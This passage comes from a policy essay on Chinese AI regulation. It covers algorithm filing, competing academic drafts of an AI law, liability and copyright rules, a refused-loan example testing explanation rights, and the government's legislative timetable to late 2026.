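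The same principles give reason to question who must file. According to the explainer, services that can shape public opinion have this extra duty because they involve risks to national security. But influence over opinion is a poor guide to the harm an algorithm can do to one person. Zhang and her co-authors use bank credit and pre-trial detention as their main examples of algorithms with power over people's lives, and neither depends on an online audience. A lender has other duties, including an impact assessment under the Personal Information Protection Law, but that assessment does not appear in the public filing system.

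Liu Tianlong (2025) points to more basic problems in *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Duty of Algorithm Recommendation Providers*, arguing that lawyers still disagree about what filing is in administrative law, that the limits of what a company must submit are unclear, and that there is no adequate mechanism for publishing the information. If filing is only a record, the regulator should accept any complete set of documents. But if it is really a licence, the regulator can keep a service off the market by refusing the filing, so the company needs reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Liu wants the law to treat filing as recording a fact, not granting permission.

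For generative AI, it is already hard to tell recording from permitting. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, of the law firm Han Kun, report in their 2023 analysis of filing and security assessments that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, and its notice referred to licences from the industry ministry and to the deep synthesis rules. The removals show that private gatekeepers can turn compliance duties into a condition of entry, though not that a missing filing alone would be enough to keep an app out.

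*Review and Exploration of the Current Situation and Future Directions of the Filing System*, a 2025 article on generative AI in a Chinese social science journal, finds that part of the problem is that agencies do not fully perform their filing duties. It recommends that they tell companies what is missing from an application, sort filings by type for review, share the information with other agencies and carry out random inspections. Inspections would address the hotel problem most directly, because they compare a company's description of its system with what the system does.

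The sanctions are mild relative to the size of the companies. Under the penalty clause, which Digital Policy Alert has published in English, regulators who find that a service has not filed can warn or publicly criticise the provider, or order it to correct the fault. They suspend updates to its information and fine it up to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. The suspension would hurt a news or video platform far more than the fine.

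Filing has not removed the need for intervention. In May 2025, after a special campaign on recommendation algorithms, the regulator said that problems persisted and that it would tighten oversight, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). The complaints included low-quality recommended content and functions that worked poorly. Without figures from before 2022, we cannot tell from this whether filing helped a little or not at all.

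### Guo Rui and decisions shared with machines

Guo Rui's work starts closer to ethics than to administration. According to Future Forum, he was lead expert of the AI ethics research group in the AI working group of China's national standards body. The 2018 white paper he helped draft proposed two basic principles, human interest and responsibility. Under the first, the final goal of AI is to benefit humanity, while the second calls for clear lines of accountability in development and use. These principles are very general, which is normal for a background document.

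By autumn 2025, when he was a visiting scholar at Harvard, Guo had become openly dissatisfied with this kind of work. In the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, he says that many ethical principles address specific issues but miss the larger change, which is that humans and machines now make decisions together. In his view, this shifts power and creates what he calls responsibility gaps, where nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

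The Arizona crash, an example Guo does not use, shows how such a gap can arise. Uber's engineers wrote the software, its managers decided how to test it, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. American investigators found that the software had kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and that the driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The tool theory in Zhang's joint paper is right that some human must be responsible, but it provides no way to divide responsibility among the people involved.

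Guo's own examples involve software that acts with less supervision. One is an American lawsuit over Comet, an AI browsing tool that operates on Amazon's site for its user, and another is Alpha Arena, an experiment in which AI agents trade cryptocurrency by themselves. He points out that the same agent might shop on one site, trade in a financial market and argue with a customer service department. A ruling on the shopping dispute would not decide what the agent may do elsewhere, so he wants lawyers to reconsider broad concepts such as agency and accountability, with human flourishing as the wider standard. His model is Yan Fu, who had to invent Chinese terms for the boundary between the individual and the collective when he translated John Stuart Mill.

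This diagnosis is persuasive about agents that cross from one field to another, but it gives judges little to apply. Ding's scenario-based approach can define what a hotel platform or a lender owes its customers, but it has more difficulty with a single agent that acts as a shopper and, minutes later, as a trader.

Guo also worries about legal authority. He recalls that an Alibaba pilot scheme for resolving disputes handled more than 90 per cent of small claims, years before ChatGPT. He asks whether the law is still mainly in public courts if private platforms settle most ordinary disputes with algorithms that nobody outside can read. He raises a similar question about companies. State-owned enterprises dominate China's energy, banking and telecommunications, but many of its leading AI firms are private or nearly so. The party-state will want to bring these AI firms into its long-term strategy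 without stifling innovation, and somebody will have to decide whose values their models follow.

A closely related argument appears in a short bilingual text from the institute's WeChat account, which a Chinese civil law website reposted. According to the text, AI differs in kind from traditional tools because it takes part in human decisions, either through its own technical nature or because society has given it that role, and both short-term and long-term ethical problems follow. A biased loan decision would be an example of a short-term problem, and the slow transfer of judgment from courts to platforms would be a long-term one. The text has no named author. Guo is a plausible author because it resembles his interview, but colleagues at one institute often share ideas, so his authorship is uncertain.

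The WeChat text seems to contradict the 2021 paper, in which Zhang and her co-authors insist that AI is a tool. The two positions are compatible if "tool" has a different meaning in each. Zhang and her co-authors mean that AI cannot bear responsibility, while the point in the WeChat text is that AI influences choices in a way that a hammer does not. A credit model can fit both descriptions, since it may effectively decide who receives a loan while the bank remains liable for the decision.

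### What came before and after the final rules

The timing of these writings limits what they could have contributed to the rules. The regulator released its draft algorithm rules on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) records. It adopted the final text on 16 November and issued it with three other agencies on 31 December. The journal received the revised version of the joint paper by Zhang and her colleagues on 1 November, between the draft and the final text, but the paper is a general survey of AI ethics and does not comment on the draft.

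One of the paper's recommendations nevertheless matches a change the regulator made. The paper urged research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, citing a 2020 book by Guo on the ethics and governance of AI. The final Article 7 requires companies to have a system for ethics review, which the August draft had not mentioned. That match alone does not show that the paper influenced the regulator, because the scholars and the drafters may have been following the same national policy. The five-year plan of March 2021 had already called for better rules on ethics review, and a national expert committee issued ethical norms for AI that September.

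In the summary of changes published with Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), Graham Webster notes that the final version also gave more agencies a part in administering the rules, a role the draft had given to the internet regulator. Negotiation between ministries is a more likely explanation for this change than legal scholarship.

The regulator's explainer appeared on 3 March 2022, too late to affect the text. It explains the law to the public and praises the rules as the first of their kind in the world. It defends the separate provisions for children, older people, workers and consumers as a way to avoid "one-size-fits-all" legislation. Ding had argued for something similar in work that the 2021 paper cites, but the explainer traces the idea to earlier statutes on data and network security. Academic studies by Liu and others criticised filing three years later, when there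 was some practice to examine.

The period between draft and final text was even shorter for the generative AI measures. According to Xie and Zhao, the regulator published its draft on 10 April 2023, and the seven agencies approved the final version on 10 July. A scholar's proposal could have influenced the measures only if it reached the drafters by then. Zhang's article on enabling governance and Ding's on copyright in AI-generated works came out more than a year later, so they could have affected only later rules.

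The Chinese government has since issued a trial guideline on ethics review for AI. In April 2026, China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) welcomed it, citing risks such as algorithmic discrimination and autonomous decision-making. Guo and Zhang had both supported ethics review for years, but so had many others, and Guo had left Renmin before the guideline appeared.

The guideline fits a broader pattern. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar outside the institute, writes in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that China has responded quickly to particular problems with targeted rules. Filing, labelling and ethics review suit this method because ministries can introduce them through administrative measures. Only the national legislature, however, could enact Zhang Jiyu's safe harbour, because it would change when an injured person can claim compensation, and the Legislation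 Law reserves the basic rules of civil liability for statutes.

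## The scholars' proposals for a comprehensive AI law

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards a comprehensive AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) identifies two groups of academics that drafted competing laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023. The other published the Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), or scholars' draft, on 16 March 2024.

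### Who wrote the drafts

Seven people wrote the scholars' draft, none of whom works at Renmin. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, 2024). The translation lists Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law first, then five academics from other universities and Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a state research academy for information technology. Zhang Linghan is easy to confuse with the institute's Zhang Jiyu, who also published on AI governance in 2024.

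The law firm Akin Gump gives a slightly different account in *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (Akin Gump, 2024), crediting the text to seven law schools "with support from other universities". The reference to seven law schools is wrong, because Cheng's academy is not a law school. Other universities may have helped, and Renmin could be one of them, but so could dozens of others.

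The Model Law is harder to attribute. DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), credits a CASS research group on AI ethics review and names no individuals. The same team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024 with many more contributors. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes them as experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, some of whom advise the government on AI legislation. Neither that article nor the public summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) names them.

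Renmin has one of China's leading law schools, so it would not be surprising if it were among the 20. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) lists the hosts of the launch as CASS, the Internet Society of China, Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong "and others". Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for internet and information law. Yang Xingfang's Legal Daily article on "AI for good" (2025) describes that version's new mechanisms for ethics review and for reassessing policy, but does not name who wrote them.

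None of these accounts names Ding, Zhang Jiyu, Guo or the institute as a drafter, adviser, reviewer or launch speaker. Nor did any of the three contribute to the 2024 symposium on whether China needs an AI law, where they might have been expected as commentators. Its eight contributors included six of the seven people who wrote the scholars' draft and Zhou Hui of CASS, so members of the two camps were publishing together. Ding's known contribution to the debate is his article on AI legislation, and Zhang Jiyu's is her article on enabling governance.

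### How the scholars' draft works

The draft has 96 articles and applies to those who develop, provide or use AI. Articles 3 to 9 set out its principles: AI should be people-centred, innovative, fair, transparent, safe and properly used, and humans should be able to supervise it. The "inclusive and prudential supervision" in Article 4 is also one of Zhang Jiyu's principles, but the phrase is common in official language, so the overlap isn't evidence of a connection.

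Article 24 would let a developer train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not disrupt its normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously. This is easy for a model trained on one publisher's archive, but it is unclear what a conspicuous mark would look like for a model trained on billions of web pages.

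One disagreement between Ding and the drafters is over copyright in AI output. Ding thinks that if companies can train for free, the output should generally be in the public domain. The draft lets companies train for free, but Article 36 also allows copyright in the output to the extent of the user's contribution, if it meets the ordinary conditions for a protected work. The user owns the copyright unless the parties agree otherwise. The positions are closer than they look, because the drafters would protect what a person added and Ding is mostly asking what protection the machine's share should get. Still, under the draft, a customer who wrote a sufficiently elaborate prompt might get a copyright, while a novelist whose books were used in training would get nothing.

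The heaviest duties apply to "critical AI". Article 50 puts four kinds of system in this class: AI used in critical infrastructure; AI with a significant impact on interests such as life, freedom and dignity; foundation models (large general models on which others build products) above a certain size, for which the draft gives no number; and any systems that other laws add. A company must register its system within seven working days of learning that it is critical. It must also appoint a person responsible for AI protection, assess the system's risks every year, tell users about dangers it finds and keep an emergency plan.

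Under the draft, each ministry would supervise AI in its own field, with a national coordinating mechanism but no new regulator. Ministries could inspect premises, copy records and test critical systems at random. This is fairly close to Ding's sectoral approach. The draft also has separate articles for courts, medicine, news, driving and credit scoring, most of them only a sentence or two long. Article 95 exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI altogether. The maximum fine for serious violations is the same as under the Personal Information Protection Law.

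The drafters use two standards for compensation. The provider of an ordinary system is liable if it breached a duty under the law and someone suffered damage. The provider of critical AI is liable unless it proves it was not at fault, which is important when all the evidence is on the provider's servers. Where a company builds a harmful product on someone else's foundation model, the company normally pays. The model's supplier shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing. Suppliers of open-source models do not share liability. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could sue on behalf of large groups, which would help with the small, widespread harms that worry Ding.

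The draft also includes forms of Zhang Jiyu's two favourite incentives, insurance and safe harbours. Article 91 lets an injured person claim directly from the provider's insurer, and Article 44 lets the insurer inspect the company and ask for a higher premium if it is careless. Under Article 93, a company with an effective compliance system can have its administrative or criminal penalties reduced or waived. This exemption does not cover compensation, so victims would not lose out as they could under a broader safe harbour. Zhang Jiyu's article came out after the draft, so it cannot have been the drafters' source. They may have talked to her earlier, or she may have read their draft. Any Chinese internet lawyer would also know both ideas.

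### The Model Law's negative list

The Model Law proposes that a new National AI Office draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. Everything else would need only a filing within ten working days of launch, similar to the current algorithm filing but covering AI in general.

Under version 1.0, an applicant for a permit must be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. The applicant also needs specialist staff, ethics review, emergency procedures and a safety assessment. The office has 10 working days to check the application and then normally up to 45 days to decide. If a technical improvement, a new setting or a new group of users changes the risk, the company has to apply again. A company that operates without a permit can be fined up to 4 per cent of its annual turnover.

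How strict this is depends almost entirely on a list that version 1.0 does not include. The office would have to publish it six months before the law took effect. A list of only a few dangerous uses would leave most companies freer than a broad definition of critical AI would. A list that covered every large model would give the office a heavy workload as soon as the law took effect. Companies had registered 117 such models with the internet regulator by March 2024, according to Global Times, and developers constantly improve their models.

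A permit lets the state stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it. Under the scholars' draft, an official must first identify a system as critical, and the company then registers it. A permit is needed only where another law requires one. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that version 2.0 kept the negative list but clearly separated permits from registration to avoid overburdening the industry. The scholars also added provisions on open-source AI and intellectual property.

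A third group, made up of four Zhejiang bodies led by Zhejiang University's law school, released a draft with eight chapters and 99 articles on 24 September 2026, Red Star News (2026) reported in its interview with Sun Xiaoxia. Scholars told Caixin for an October 2026 article that the draft protects users' rights while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

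The Zhejiang group published version 2.0 six weeks later, on 7 November. Yang Feng (2026), in *Zhejiang University Releases Version 2.0 of Its Proposed AI Law*, describes new rules for AI agents that order food, transfer money or operate other apps for a user. The issues include whether the user must pay if the agent orders the wrong lunch, whether giving the agent a task also gives it legal authority to make contracts, and whether a platform can turn the agent away even though the user has agreed. Guo had raised the last issue a year earlier when discussing the lawsuit over Amazon and the Comet browser. Many lawyers were following that public dispute, so the overlap is not evidence that he had a part in the draft.

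### A refused loan under Article 35

Suppose a bank's app refuses Mr Wu a loan of 50,000 yuan without any employee looking at his application. He already has some rights under the Personal Information Protection Law. The two academic proposals would change these rights in different ways.

| | Existing law, Article 24 | Scholars' draft, Article 35 | Model Law 1.0, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a demand | A person on whom the decision has a major effect | A person or organisation whose interests the AI may significantly affect | An AI user, if the effect on individual interests is large |
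| Explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a complaint if it is unreasonable |
| Refusal of a decision made by AI alone | Yes | Yes | No such right |
| New decision with human participation | Not stated | Yes | No such right |

The scholars' draft would give Mr Wu the most rights. He could ask why the system turned him down, reject the decision and have it made again with a human taking part. If the provider refused any of this, Article 40 would require it to explain why within a reasonable time, and he could go to court. A small company that was refused a loan would have the same rights, whereas the Personal Information Protection Law protects only individuals.

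The applicant could not demand the loan, and the employee who reviews his application may reach the same decision. Article 35 does not specify how much work the review must involve, so an employee who glances at the score for ten seconds and presses "confirm" has arguably participated. A bank could also have an employee confirm the initial decision and then argue that AI did not make it alone.

The word "provider" creates a second difficulty. Article 35 directs these demands to the AI provider, which the draft defines as whoever provides AI products and services. If the bank built the model and offers it through its own app, the bank is probably the provider. But if the bank bought the model from a technology company, the bank may be only a user, and Mr Wu would have to put his questions to a company he has never heard of, which may not have his file. The Model Law has a similar problem because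 it gives the right to "AI users", and it is not clear that an applicant scored by a bank is a user. Existing law avoids both problems by placing the duty on whoever handles the personal data.

Other articles might help Mr Wu or confuse matters. Article 34 restricts the use of AI to evaluate someone's credit without consent or another legal basis, but most loan forms contain a consent box. Article 32 requires providers to avoid discrimination on several grounds, including "economic capacity". Read literally, this would stop a lender from considering whether Mr Wu can repay. The drafters presumably meant unreasonable discrimination, but a court would have to read "unreasonable" into the text.

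Ding's views only partly fit Article 35. He supports a right to explanation, but bases it on trust and would vary its content with the industry and the stakes. Article 35 applies the same rule to banks, hospitals and dating apps once the effect is significant. The Model Law is closer to his view on this point, since its Article 36 requires providers to consider risk, setting and the state of the technology when they respond. Ding would also put the main duty on the bank, as the business applying the AI, under financial law. His doubts about data rights apply here too, since Mr Wu must find out that a machine made the decision before he can ask for an explanation.

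Zhang Jiyu's joint paper with Zhang Zhaoxiang and Tan Tieniu gives Article 35 more support, because the three authors insist that humans remain responsible. A right to a new decision with human participation follows from that, although they did not propose this clause. Zhang Jiyu's preference for leaving companies room to experiment could count against the article if reviews proved expensive. The drafters could have thought of Article 35 without her or Ding, since two of its three rights were already in Chinese law and the EU's data protection regulation has long let people ask for human intervention in automated decisions.

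### Whether to legislate now

In a 2024 article, Zhang Linghan presents a Chinese AI law partly as a matter of international competition over rules as well as technology. She accepts that nobody knows how AI will develop, and favours a statute of general provisions that would draw on China's experience with internet legislation and leave the details for later.

The draft she helped write is more detailed than that law would be. Its opening chapter could serve as a set of general provisions, but the draft also sets deadlines in working days, rules for social media bots and a formula for dividing liability among developers, providers and users. If the technology changes quickly, these parts are the most likely to become outdated.

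Mei Xiaying, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, argues that the time for a unified statute is not yet fully ripe. *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* (Mei, 2025), published in Renmin's law journal *The Jurist*, gives three reasons. First, lawmakers have not completed the change in thinking that AI requires. Second, law can respond to technology only to a limited extent and after a delay. Third, a unified law for a new field ought to contain something new and form a coherent system, which Mei thinks is not yet possible. Such a law would need to rest on two ideas, deep learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, and that relationship is still changing.

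Mei also argues that transparency, accountability and explainability cannot form a consistent theory until someone opens the "black box" of the algorithm. If so, Mr Wu's right to an explanation has a weak foundation. But his right to a human decision does not depend on opening the black box. An employee can review his income and repayment history without understanding the model, which is a good reason to put both rights in the same article.

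Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024), both of Zhejiang University, had already argued in *Mode Selection and System Expansion of China's Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that research should turn from whether to legislate to how to write the law, because an AI law was on the State Council's plan for 2023. They proposed a basic law with two branches, one on promoting the industry and one on technical standards. Their argument from the plan does not really answer Mei, since a government can put a law on its plan too early. Wang Yi's 2026 article comes closer by arguing that waiting also does harm, through gaps and duplication between existing rules, though it was not written as a reply to Mei.

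Procuratorate Daily's *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?* (2026) describes an early consensus among scholars by October 2026 that China should neither expect to write one all-inclusive law in a single step nor let AI develop unchecked. Several of the experts it interviewed brought up the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to control early on, when its dangers are hard to foresee, but very expensive to control by the time they are plain.

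Events since March 2024 give some support to both sides. Article 48 of the scholars' draft required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, and regulators introduced both in September 2025 without an AI law. Mei could fairly say that China lost little on labeling by waiting for a statute. But ministries could not have introduced the presumption of fault for critical AI in the same way, because it changes who wins a lawsuit. The case for legislating soon is strongest for such rules, which make up a fairly small part of either draft.

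### The official timetable

The government has promised an AI law more than once. According to Akin Gump, the State Council planned to send a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2024. The draft was not public in April 2024, and no AI law was passed that year. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, called for better laws, regulations and policies on AI, as Cao (2026) notes in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. The recommendations did not specify whether this meant one statute or several.

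Officials became more definite during 2026. At the legislature's annual meeting in the spring, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields. In Chinese legislative planning, "research" usually comes before a bill is ready for review. On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the commission would speed up the AI law itself, according to TMTPost's *NDRC Will Speed Up the Legislative Process for the AI Law* (2026).

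Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the agency, gave the fullest statement on 3 November. As Caixin reported in *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), Wang promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation that would supply the main framework. Separate rules would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, while safety standards and ethical norms would apply throughout an AI system's life cycle. The plan combines a general statute with rules for particular settings, so Zhang Linghan and Ding could each support parts of it.

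Wang also said that companies would get transition periods and guidance, and that regulators would set up sandboxes for individual industries, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Both academic drafts provide for a sandbox, but so does the new five-year plan.

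None of these statements, as reported, came with a bill or a date for one, and Caixin wrote on 4 November that China still had no national AI statute. The planning agency's promise does not bind the legislature. Even if a bill had reached the Standing Committee in December 2026, the usual three readings at two-month intervals would run until about April 2027.
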